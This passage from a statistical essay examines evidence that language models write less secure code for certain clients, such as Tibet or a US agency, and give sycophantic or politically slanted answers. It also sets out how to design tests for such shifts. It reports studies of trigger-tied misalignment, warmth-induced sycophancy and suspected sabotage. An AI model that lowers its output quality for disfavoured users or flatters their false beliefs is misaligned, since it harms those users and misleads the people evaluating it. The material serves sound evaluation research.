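The table applies this to the 8.2-point difference, with assumed values of ρ and *s*.

| ρ | *s* | Standard error | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.8 points | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.7 points | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 20 points | 3.9 points | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 30 points | 5.0 points | 1.6 |

Pairing strengthens the result if mentioning Tibet affects every task about equally, but the result is weaker if the effect is concentrated in a few tasks, because another set of 50 might contain fewer of them. For example, if the code for five tasks went from always secure to always vulnerable and the other 45 tasks did not change, the standard deviation of the changes across tasks would be 30 points.

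CrowdStrike could run a much stronger test on its own data. Each place or group appears in 12 descriptions, which gives 3,000 responses. A difference of 2 percentage points between a group and the prompts naming no group would then reach a *z* of about 2, before allowing for variation between tasks. CrowdStrike states that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet led to significantly less secure code. But it has not published the rate for each group, the test it used, any correction for multiple comparisons, or how the Western models' code changed under the same descriptions. The last omission matters most, because if Western models also write worse code for Tibet, Chinese political training is an unlikely cause.

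### The judge and the refusals

Mistakes that the judge makes at the same rate for every client would make the effect look smaller. If the judge wrongly flags a share *f* of secure programs and misses a share *g* of vulnerable ones, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by 1 − *f* − *g*. The judge could create a difference only if its error rates depended on the client, and to produce all 8.2 points, it would have to flag secure programs about 10 points more often when the client is in Tibet.

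The 85 human ratings cannot rule this out, since they average less than one per description. CrowdStrike has not said whether the judge saw the system prompt. Even a judge that saw only the code could often identify the client, because models put names into page titles and comments. One follow-up website was called "Uyghurs Unchained". The judge might also rate the same flaw as more serious in software for a power station than in a blog. Swapping the names in finished programs and scoring them again would show how much the client's identity affects the judge's scores.

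The human-checked sample may also differ from the R1 results in how often the code was vulnerable. The judge's 91% accuracy on 85 answers means it made eight errors. If the reported F1 score of 0.89, which combines missed flaws and false alarms, refers to vulnerable code, then eight errors imply that the person labelled between 36% and 49% of the answers vulnerable, about twice R1's baseline rate. The sample may have included answers from weaker models, on which the judge could be more or less accurate.

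Refusals don't explain the Tibet result, because R1 flatly refused only for Falun Gong and the Islamic State. For those two groups, refusals could change which tasks were scored. CrowdStrike probably left refusals out of the total, because the 42.1% rate for the Islamic State is impossible with 250 responses (105 would be 42.0% and 106 would be 42.4%). Even if the code for each task stayed the same, the vulnerability rate among the remaining answers would rise if R1 mostly refused the safer tasks and fall if it mostly refused the riskier ones. Comparing the groups task by task would remove most of this distortion.

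### The charge of selective reporting

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, an article for the law and security site Lawfare, suspected CrowdStrike of choosing its worst results to publish. CrowdStrike gave a rate for prompts about industrial control systems in Tibet but none for Tibet in other contexts, or for Taiwan or Hong Kong. Uren assumed that the missing rates were lower.

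That is likely, since CrowdStrike's headline figure is an increase of "up to 50%" and it describes the Tibet increase as almost 50% (the exact figure is 43%). The highest of many noisy rates also tends to overstate the true effect. Combining twelve contexts with the six places, groups and disputes that are sensitive in China gives 72 descriptions. If every one had a true rate of 19%, the highest measured rate would still be about 25% on average, only slightly below the observed 27.2%.

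CrowdStrike sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in warnings about AI coding tools. This is a good reason to ask for the full data, but it doesn't make the result false. CrowdStrike's interpretation was also fairly restrained. It called R1 a very capable coding model, described the effect as a long-run average, and thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code.

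FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, went further, writing that R1's performance "declined dramatically" and linking the findings to cyber espionage. Uren quotes a Republican congressman who took the research as proof that the Chinese Communist Party would use any tool to undermine American security. An increase of 8 points with no established cause doesn't support either interpretation.

### Why a client's name might affect code

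CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is that the model learned an unintended association. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to connect words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad. When those words appear in the prompt, the model may behave worse in general, including when it writes code. CrowdStrike compares this to *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely.

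Independent evidence suggests that R1 treats Chinese political topics differently. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that R1's answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China deviated from those of a group of mostly Western models in all ten categories tested. Its answers on sensitive US topics did not deviate. The version of R1 hosted by Amazon did not deviate on the Chinese topics either, so the behaviour may depend on how a provider deploys the model.

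Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that training can tie bad behaviour to an innocent-looking cue. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but when they changed the road trip in "I feel bored on a road trip" to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations. When 20% of the mix was insecure code, 22.3% of the model's answers were misaligned with a system prompt asking for a code-like format, compared with less than 0.4% without it.

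These results make CrowdStrike's hypothesis plausible but don't confirm it. The fish recipes were poisonous, so the model learned the bad behaviour together with its cue. Nobody has shown that R1's training paired Tibet with bad code. For the hypothesis to hold, training on hostile text about a group would have to worsen the code a model writes for that group. Researchers could test this by training a model on hostile text about an invented group and then asking it to write programs for that group.

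Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike and other experts told the Washington Post that R1's worse code might come from deliberate sabotage or from training data containing poorer code from regions such as Tibet. CrowdStrike also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's answers, and it often showed stronger biases than R1. Meta had pre-trained that model, so the bias probably did not come from DeepSeek's pre-training data alone. To show that the Llama model's bias came from R1's answers, CrowdStrike would need to publish the same measurements for the original Llama.

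A less political explanation is that almost any change of wording can affect security. In *The Language of Security*, Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) removed one phrase at a time from 150 programming requests and gave the variants to three open models. Removing opening clauses or phrases that stated conditions made vulnerabilities more common. In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that models produced more insecure code for the same 165 tasks as the requests became vaguer, although no version mentioned security. Instructions can also improve security. The training company Secure Code Warrior reported in November 2026 that curated security rules cut the measured risk in AI-written code by up to 70%.

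Those changes altered what the model knew about the job, whereas a client's location should not affect a PayPal script. But Cicalese and colleagues cite a study in which one irrelevant clause lowered GPT-4's accuracy by up to 65%, so R1 may have written worse code for Tibet because the phrase was unusual. CrowdStrike's list has no control for this, such as a client in Bhutan or one run by Quakers. The Islamic State had the highest published rate, and it is the only group on the list that governments outside China also widely condemn. That fits a general association with bad actors at least as well as one specific to Chinese politics.

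### Later Chinese and Western models

The closest follow-up is *What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the US defence contractor Booz Allen. It uses CrowdStrike's prompt template on four newer Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6, and adds neutral clients, such as a restaurant and a football fan club, which CrowdStrike's main experiment lacked. However, its main result concerns a different trigger. It compares the code models write for an internal administration tool when the client is a US government agency with the code they write when the prompt names no client.

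| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% |

The opposite changes for Qwen3-Coder and Claude are informative because rescaling the measure cannot turn a rise and a fall into the same effect. But they come from one task, with at most 15 repetitions per condition and no published uncertainty intervals. Because of refusals, Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities, fewer than the 1,080 combinations of model, task and client in English alone.

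The results also don't support a general rule that Chinese models write worse code for Americans. Kimi showed no change, and Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) reports that Kimi's overall vulnerability score was lower than Claude's. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that R1 wrote its most secure code for American clients in CrowdStrike's tests.

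Booz Allen mainly reports refusals for prompts about politically sensitive groups. It wrote matched versions of requests for US agencies, one involving China and one involving Russia. This is a good way to separate reluctance to help the US government from reluctance to offend China. According to the technical appendix, the Chinese models always refused the China version and accepted the Russia version. This conflicts with the report's average refusal rates on China-related tasks, which ranged from 8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro to 80% for MiniMax. Booz Allen also mentions that code was more vulnerable on topics such as Taiwanese independence, but it gives no rates, so the study does not replicate the Tibet result.

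Booz Allen sells evaluations of AI models and used the findings to call for a ban on Chinese models in government and critical infrastructure. Two outside experts gave Fox News different assessments. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London thought the causal claims were unsupported and the political cues unnatural. Lenart Heim, an independent researcher, found the study credible but doubted that developers had planted the triggers or that the effect was large in practice. Heim added that coding agents may pick up such cues without anyone typing them, for example from a licence notice that names a government agency.

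The best evidence that the client's identity affects a model's code is for Qwen3-Coder, because a second company found an effect in the same direction. *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the AI security company Hirundo described flaws in 70% of the applications the model wrote for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. The 19% gap given in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US* (Arghire, 2026) is the relative increase, equivalent to 11 percentage points. If the results are independent, a gap of that size would need about 145 applications per group to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

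The gap disappeared after Hirundo adjusted the model. If the original gap was real, this suggests that further training can remove the behaviour without reteaching the model secure programming. A gap that arose by chance would also tend to shrink on a second measurement, so the repair is convincing only if an unadjusted copy, retested at the same time, still shows the gap.

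## Warmth training, political slant and errors that favour one side

CrowdStrike kept the programming task fixed and varied the client. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, similarly varied what users revealed about their moods and beliefs when asking factual questions. They compared five models with versions they had retrained to sound warmer. Nearly all the warm versions matched the originals on standard benchmarks, but the warm versions made more mistakes in conversation, especially when users were sad or had stated a false belief.

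### Training five models to sound warmer

The training data came from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations containing 3,667 replies. GPT-4o rewrote each reply in a warmer style. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes its instructions, which were to express empathy and validate the user's feelings while preserving all factual details and adding little text. The researchers checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and two Llama-3.1 models (8 and 70 billion parameters), and tested the versions that had trained on the data twice.

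The models answered open-ended questions from four sets, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Test | Subject | Rise in error rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical questions | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

The average rise, adjusted for model and task, was 7.4 points. The abstract reports a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is more than the average rise on any of the four tests.

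The researchers then added a sentence or two to each question. For example, they asked for the capital of France and added a false belief, "I think the answer is London." The next table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| Added to the question | Extra errors in warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference | 5.2 |
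| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The error is directional if the user's false belief draws the warm model toward London rather than toward just any wrong city. Only part of the increase in errors fits this description. Warm models' error rates were about 7 percentage points higher even when users stated no belief, and a false belief widened the gap by about 4 more. Sadness alone widened it as much as a false belief did, although a user who expresses only sadness has given the model no claim to agree with.

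Some of the widening may also come from the percentage scale, because even the original models made more errors when users stated false beliefs. Warmth training raised the log-odds of an error by 0.43 on average. A shift of that size can raise an error rate by at most 10.6 points, and only if the rate starts near 45%. The observed increases of 11.0 and 12.1 points are just above that limit, so the scale could explain much of the widening but not all of it.

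Ibrahim and colleagues recorded whether each answer was wrong, but not whether it repeated the user's claim. They also tested only false beliefs. A model that leans toward the user should become more accurate when the user is right, while a model that is merely distracted by extra text should not. Adding sentences about stakes did not widen the gap, which already makes distraction unlikely.

### Benchmarks and the cold control

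On MMLU and GSM8K, the warm models scored about as well as the originals, except for the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often. This suggests that most of the models kept their knowledge but used it less reliably in conversation. Asking the same MedQA questions in exam and conversational form would test that explanation directly.

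To find out whether any fine-tuning would have had this effect, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. This is good evidence that the style mattered, at least for Qwen and Llama, whose warm and cold versions were trained with identical settings. The cold version of GPT-4o was trained with a lower learning-rate multiplier than the warm one (0.1 instead of 0.25), which may explain part of the difference between them.

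The warm models' shorter replies explain little of the effect. Their replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Using a system prompt to ask the original models to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

### Signed error

On *N* questions with right answers, the mean signed error is the number of errors toward side A minus the number toward side B, as a share of all questions:

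$$\bar e = \frac{n_A - n_B}{N}.$$

Suppose two models answer 200 questions about disputed facts, half with correct answers that favour A and half with correct answers that favour B.

| | Correct | Errors toward A | Errors toward B | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 160 | 30 | 10 | +0.10 |
| Model 2 | 160 | 10 | 30 | −0.10 |

Both models are 80% accurate, so a leaderboard would rank them equally. If errors were equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about once in 450 tries.

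Whether a test detects directional distortion depends on the axis it uses. A model that agrees with every user makes left-leaning errors with left-wing users and right-leaning errors with right-wing users. If the test includes equal numbers of both, these errors cancel out on a left–right axis, and the model could pass a test of political slant. Scoring the errors by whether they lean toward or away from the user's belief would reveal the distortion, because they all lean toward it.

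### Mirrored prompts

Many political questions have no right answer to count errors against. Testers can instead send matched requests from opposing sides, such as a request for an essay in favour of gun control and another for an essay against it. If *q* is the quality of each reply, or how far it agrees with the user, the average difference over *N* pairs is

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(q_i^{A} - q_i^{B}\right).$$

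A positive value means the model treats side A better. Averaging the absolute differences instead shows how uneven the treatment is, but not which side the model favours.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of this kind with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies on three measures: whether both prompts in a pair received similar depth, engagement and evidence, whether the replies acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused to answer. On the main measure, even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

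These percentages don't show which side a model favours. If one model favours the left in all 10 uneven pairs out of 100, and another favours the left in five and the right in five, both score 90%, but only the first has a slant. The scores also compare configured products more than the underlying models, because Claude had a system prompt that asked for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt.

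A Claude model grading Claude may favour it. When Anthropic used GPT-5 as a second grader, the two graders agreed on 92% of even-handedness judgements, compared with 85% between human raters in a similar exercise. That makes simple favouritism toward Claude less likely, though two models trained on similar text could share a slant. The graders' results differed most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply sounded helpful but did not engage with the request.

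OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores single replies instead of pairs. About 500 questions cover 100 topics, each in five versions from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 graded the replies on five axes:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully where several views are legitimate
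- refusing without a good reason.

On OpenAI's scale of political bias, which runs from 0 to 1 (most biased), GPT-4o scored up to 0.107 and o3 up to 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero, so a score of zero is not a practical standard of neutrality. OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies show political bias, but that is a share of all replies, including those on non-political subjects, so it is weak evidence of how often bias appears in political conversations.

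In one of OpenAI's results, emotionally charged liberal prompts pulled the models away from objectivity more than emotionally charged conservative prompts did. A model may therefore shift toward the views of users on both sides, but shift further for one side.

### Independent tests in 2026

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, reran Anthropic's pairs on newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.5 90%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 82% and Grok 4.3 53%. Grok 4 had scored 96% in Anthropic's test, but the two tests used different graders, and Anthropic ran Grok 4 with its developer's system prompt. Establishing a decline would require testing both models under the same conditions.

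Their own test uses 50 sets of paired subjects, such as socialism and capitalism. In one example, GPT-5.5 criticized Christianity at length when asked, but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a narrower critique. The leading models scored only 25 to 47% on *Sentiment Consistency*, which measures whether the rhetoric in the two replies is equally favourable, and 64 to 88% on *Helpfulness Consistency*.

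Helpfulness Consistency averages the grader's separate scores for each reply, so it does not measure a difference between sides. A model that fully helps one side and never helps the other scores 50%, as does a model that half-helps both. Phan and colleagues report the two measures together because each is easy to satisfy alone. A model can look balanced by hedging everything, or look helpful by adopting every user's framing. Anthropic's even-handedness prompt raised Claude's balance score and lowered its helpfulness score by about as much.

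One-sided refusals can also dominate such results. *Poli-Bias* (2026) swaps the countries in legally equivalent scenarios and compares the differences between the replies with those in control pairs, since two replies are never identical. The two Qwen3.5 models with the largest gaps rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22% and 14% of the main pairs, compared with at most 3% for the other models. Excluding such pairs substantially reduced the two models' gaps, because much of the apparent difference in analysis was a difference in whether they engaged at all.

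### State-aligned answers in Chinese models

Capability benchmarks reveal little about slant, as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking shows. In the *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* by NIST, the US standards agency, the model scored 93% on a mathematics contest and GPT-5 scored 92%. On a set of questions sensitive in China, Kimi agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. These figures need a baseline, because some talking points may be true or widely held. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that US models agreed with 2 to 3% of misleading party narratives in an earlier NIST test, which is not directly comparable.

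Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10 to 60% of the time, and the others refused at most 3% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese weapons scientist. The gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which makes a general weakness in the Chinese models a less likely explanation. The study is observational, so it cannot prove that regulation caused the difference.

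The effect reaches questions that have nothing to do with China. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Slovak research institute CEIAS, asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. Party framing displaced much of the answer in 24% of English replies and 59% of Mandarin replies on the ten most affected topics. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 soon turned to China's commitment to peaceful development. However, the test ran each question once through a service that uses several hosts, so some of the slant may come from a host's settings.

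Western models also use state-aligned framing more often when prompted in Chinese. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) found that, in models that accept images, prompting in Chinese multiplied the odds of such framing by 3.7, with a similar effect across model families. The training text is a likely reason. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that at least 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a widely used open dataset shared long passages with state-coordinated media, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia.

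They also tested the effect of such text directly by continuing to pre-train a small Llama model. After training on 6,400 articles scripted by the Chinese state, its answers in Chinese about China's government were more favourable than the base model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text moved the answers in the same direction, but less. This is better causal evidence than any comparison between finished products, but the model had previously been trained on relatively little Chinese, and one trained on more might shift less.

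### What counts as neutral

A mirrored test treats equal replies as the zero point. That is reasonable only if both requests deserve equal treatment. Let *v* be the score that a fair and accurate reply would earn on each side, and *s* the model's slant. Then

$$q^{A} - q^{B} = (v^{A} - v^{B}) + s.$$

The difference in scores equals the slant only when the two *v* terms are equal. Suppose a tester asks for the best evidence that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii, and then for the best evidence that he was born in Kenya. An accurate model might score 0.9 for the strength of its evidence on Hawaii and 0.2 on Kenya. Its measured slant would be 0.7, while a model that gave both claims equally weak support would pass. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) uses Obama's birthplace to illustrate false balance, in which a writer presents opposing views as equally credible despite clear evidence for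 one.

Few test pairs are as lopsided as this, but many are somewhat uneven. Phan and colleagues pair Obama with Reagan, and there is no reason to expect their records to support equally strong criticism. Anthropic's grader checks for evidence of similar strength on both sides, which could penalize accurate answers when the evidence differs. Hiding the names is one way to separate the effect of evidence from that of identity. *Polistemics* (2026) gives models the same evidence about political parties under their real names and under labels such as "Party A". If a difference in treatment disappears under the labels, the party's identity probably caused it.

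Expert judgement allows for evidence that is stronger on one side. Under the standards in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), false equivalence between strong and weak claims is a failure of neutrality, but so is refusing to argue a side that the user has requested. *NewsBench* (2026) uses expert labels to calibrate its AI judge, and a senior expert settles disagreements in the test set. Expert judgement works best for factual questions. On abortion, experts can correct medical or legal claims, but their expertise does not determine how to weigh the values involved, and a panel that leans one way would build that lean into the standard.

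For such questions, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, propose asking the people who disagree. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the approval that a reply *y* receives from each side. They consider only replies that no alternative could improve for one side without costing the other, a set called the Pareto frontier *P*, and choose

$$y^{*} = \arg\min_{y \in P}\left|s_1(y) - s_2(y)\right|.$$

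When the choice is limited to the frontier, a useless reply that both sides dislike equally doesn't count as neutral. In a study of 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, replies with a short paragraph from each side met this standard most often. Approval of these replies differed by less than 5% between sides on average, and was less than 10% lower than approval of replies that took the reader's side. The default replies of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama received more approval from liberals on average, while Grok's did not.

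Approval is a poor guide to factual accuracy because people may like replies that confirm their mistaken beliefs, and warm models tend to give such replies. Stray and colleagues therefore limit their definition to questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and exclude questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. The boundary is not always clear, because support for a carbon tax depends partly on what people believe about the climate.

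The dispute over whether to use symmetry or evidence as the reference affects training as well as measurement. Phan and colleagues reward a model for giving an answer midway between a left-wing and a right-wing one, both written by Gemini, and acknowledge that the midpoint need not be the consensus. They also cite a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues, which found that training models to be truthful made them lean left. Someone who uses symmetry as the reference would call that lean a bias to remove, while someone who uses the evidence would first ask whether the test had counted accurate answers as left-wing.

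A tester who wants to know only whether an update changed a model's slant can use the earlier version as the reference, as Waight and colleagues did with the base Llama model. If a fair reply would earn the same scores on both dates, the *v* terms cancel:

$$(q^{A}-q^{B})_{\text{after}} - (q^{A}-q^{B})_{\text{before}} = s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}}.$$

The tester no longer has to decide what a neutral answer would be, but cannot tell whether the update added a slant or corrected an old one. The cancellation also fails if the update makes the model worse in general. Suppose compression lowers the model's score for presenting evidence that Obama was born in Hawaii from 0.9 to 0.6, and leaves its score for Kenya at 0.2. The difference shrinks from 0.7 to 0.4, which looks like a shift toward the Kenya claim, although the model has only become worse at presenting good evidence.

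## How to design a test for selective and directional change

Even when a tester compares a model with its earlier version, a general loss of capability, a software fault, or an unlucky set of questions can look like a slant or like damage to one domain. To tell these apart, the tester has to keep everything but the model constant, use comparable items in several domains, and run the same test on models whose damage is already known.

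### Keeping everything but the model the same

The tester begins by fixing the exact weights of both versions, the harness and the sampling settings, because even details that should make no difference can change some answers. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) reran Llama-3.1-8B on about 25,000 benchmark items without changing anything, and 1.3% of the items switched between right and wrong. Different hardware or serving software raised that share to 2.4–2.8%. These switches came from numerical rounding and mostly cancelled out, but a fault in the serving software can change scores much more. In the same study, a 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B scored 18%, compared with 57% for the original. A spot check of the same weights in another program showed a much smaller drop.

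The reasoning setting can hide a change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned the small model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and then asked it questions that offered more resources or power than it needed. With reasoning on, the model declined these offers about as often as a version trained only on correct advice (the gap was 1 point). With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points. The tester should therefore run both versions at every setting that people use. Kaplan also found that the unmodified model's scores varied by up to 3 points between servers, so the tester should run both versions on the same server.

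Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to make answers repeat. At temperature zero, the model always gets right a true/false item that it used to get right 60% of the time, and always gets wrong an item that was at 40%. In Miller's example, this rounding triples the variance between items. Collecting several answers to each item reduces noise without that side effect. If the items' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two answers per item cut the variance of the average score by a third, and four cut it in half. More repeats can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of items.

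### Choosing the items

Items in different domains should match in difficulty and discriminating power, measured on reference models other than the old and new versions. Items of middling difficulty are the most useful, because an item is most informative when its difficulty is close to the model's ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses this standard result from educational testing. In the logistic model, an item's information is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), where *a* is its discriminating power and *P* is the chance of a correct answer. For equal *a*, an item with a 50% chance of a correct answer therefore gives about five times as much information as one with a 95% chance.

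Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping items that are unlikely to flip between right and wrong. They ran the original model ten times on MMLU-Pro and found that 5,604 of the 12,032 items were either right every time or wrong every time. Dropping those items shortened the benchmark by almost half but kept 86% of the flips in one compressed version of the model and 89% in another. This method can distort comparisons between domains. For example, if half the items in a code test would never have flipped, removing them doubles the code loss in percentage points but leaves the mathematics loss unchanged.

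A worse mistake is to keep only the items that the old model answered correctly. Some of those answers were lucky, so the old model would score lower on a second run, and the new model will seem less capable even if the two are identical.

The test should also use every answer format in each domain, so that the tester does not mistake trouble with long, exact output for lost programming skill. For example, the tester can ask for the output of a short program both as a written answer and as a multiple-choice answer, and do the same with mathematics problems. Wang and Bagci found that this kind of design works well for short answers, where the sum of a task effect and a format effect explained a median of 89% of the variation in the logarithm of fragility.

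### Recording what went wrong

For each answer, the tester records whether the model refused, produced an unusable format or got the content wrong. This adds a format term to the earlier formula for refusals:

$$\text{accuracy} = P(\text{answers}) \times P(\text{usable format} \mid \text{answers}) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{usable}).$$

Suppose a model answered every code question in a usable format and got 80% right. If the new version answers 95% of the questions, and 80% of those answers are in a usable format, its score falls to 61% even though it still gets 80% of the usable answers right. As with refusals alone, the tester should also compare the versions on the questions where both gave a usable answer.

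Raw outputs are worth keeping because the scoring program may be wrong. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports that a model's score on GSM8K rose from 23% to 57% when only the rule for finding the final answer in its text was changed.

To test for directional change, the tester adds mirrored items, with right answers split evenly between the two sides. For questions of value, the tester adds matched requests instead.

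### Registering predictions

Before running the new model, the tester writes down the domains, the items, the scoring rules, the size of loss that would matter and the direction of any expected slant. Otherwise the tester can easily pick the domain that happened to fall furthest and present it as the one suspected from the start. A tester who does choose domains by their results can check them with new questions, as Kaplan did. A preliminary run covered seven aspects of behaviour, and Kaplan picked the two with the clearest shifts and wrote new questions for both. The drop on self-interest shrank from 18 points in the preliminary run to 12 on the new questions, as effects selected for their size tend to do when measured again.

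A registered prediction is also useful when it fails. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) predicted losses of 0.59 and 1.05 rating points for two models with known damage. The test detected both losses and ranked them correctly, but both were about twice as large as predicted. The earlier measurements had used a different sampling method and lacked multi-step problems, so the miss showed that a loss measured under one set of conditions may differ under another.

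### The regression

A mixed logistic regression can estimate the common loss, the selective losses and the slant together. Let *m* be 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one. For item *i*, in domain *D* and format *F*, the log-odds of a correct answer are

$$\log\frac{P_{im}}{1-P_{im}} = u_i - m\big[a_i(\delta + s_D) + g_F + v_i\big] + m\,k\,x_i .$$

- *u* is how easy the item was for the old model.
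- *a*, δ and *s* have the same meanings as before: discriminating power, the common loss of ability and the additional loss in one domain.
- *g* is the additional loss in one answer format.
- *v* is the additional loss on one item, which averages zero.
- *x* is +1 if the right answer favours side A, −1 if it favours side B, and 0 if the item has no sides.
- *k* is the shift toward side A.

The regression is "mixed" because it treats *u* and *v* as random draws from a population of items and estimates the other terms as fixed quantities. Estimating *v* requires several answers per item, because with only one the tester can't tell whether an item became harder or the new model missed it by chance.

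Suppose accuracy rises from 80% to 90% on items where A is right and falls from 80% to 70% on items where B is right. With equal numbers of each, overall accuracy stays at 80%, but *k* is about 0.7 logits. If the model had simply become worse, accuracy would have fallen in both groups and *k* would have stayed near zero.

Data from two domains determine only the difference between their *s* terms, so establishing the common loss requires several other domains.

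Educational testers call this problem *differential item functioning*. An item functions differently if people of equal ability from two groups have unequal chances of getting it right. Here the groups are the old and new models, *v* is the differential functioning of a single item, and *s* is the differential functioning of a whole domain. Testers judge whether two test-takers have equal ability by using "anchor" items, which they assume work the same way in both groups. The choice of anchors can determine the conclusion, so it should be stated in the registered plan.

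Differences between single items can be large. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared benchmark items in English with their translations. On MGSM, a set of school arithmetic problems, 48.3% of the items functioned differently across languages, and the average shift in difficulty was 1.14 logits. On MMLU, the figures were 31.8% and 1.50 logits. Translation probably disturbs items more than a model update does, but the result shows why the regression needs a *v* term. Without it, five programming problems that all depend on one unfamiliar library could look like a general loss of coding ability.

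### A worked example

Suppose a tester runs the old and new versions of a model once on each of 1,000 mathematics items and 164 code items, the same number as in HumanEval.

| | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,000 | 164 |
| Right before, wrong after (lost) | 60 | 14 |
| Wrong before, right after (gained) | 30 | 6 |
| Change in score | −3.0 points | −4.9 points |
| Standard error | 0.9 points | 2.7 points |
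| 95% interval | −4.9 to −1.1 | −10.2 to +0.4 |

Because both versions answered the same items, the standard error depends only on the items that flipped. With *b* items lost and *c* gained out of *n*,

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right].$$

Without pairing, a fall in the mathematics score from 80% to 77% would look like possible noise, because treating the two runs as independent samples would give an interval from −6.6 to +0.6. McNemar's test also uses pairing, and it produces a p-value. If the two versions were equally good, each flipped item would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The probability of 60 or more losses among 90 flipped items, or of 30 or fewer, would then be about 0.2%. For code, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would be 12%.

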